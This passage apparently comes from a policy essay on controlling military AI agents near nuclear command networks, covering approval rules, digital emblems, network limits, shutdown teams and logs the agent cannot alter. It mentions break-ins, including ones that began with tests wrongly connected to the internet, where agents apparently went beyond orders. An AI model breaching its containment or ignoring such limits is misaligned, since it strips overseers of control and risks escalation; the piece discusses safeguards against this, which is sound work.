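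The Pentagon wanted quick approval because a long process can delay an operation until it is no longer useful. A compromise would keep quick approval for most targets but require a senior decision wherever nuclear and conventional networks might meet. Planners often cannot be sure where those networks meet, so they would have to request a senior decision when in doubt.

Governments could also order their AI agents to stay out of nuclear networks, and each could mark its own systems so that other states' agents would recognise them. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a similar digital emblem for hospitals and aid organisations. A nuclear version would be much harder to agree on, because the marks would also help an enemy find the systems, and a state could put them on ordinary military networks to protect those too.

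The Hugging Face break-in showed that an order alone would not be enough. A military could restrict which networks an agent can connect to, limit how long it runs without permission, and let a separate team shut it down. Companies and government testers need similar limits, because some of the 2026 break-ins began with tests that were wrongly connected to the internet. But these restrictions each make an agent less useful, so a state that fears losing a war may remove them.

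An easier safeguard is for an agent's operators to keep a log that the agent cannot alter. Their government then has a better chance of finding out what the agent did and telling a rival over a hotline. The rival may not believe the account, and sharing the log could expose how the operation worked. An agent inside an isolated network might also be unable to send records back in time to be useful.
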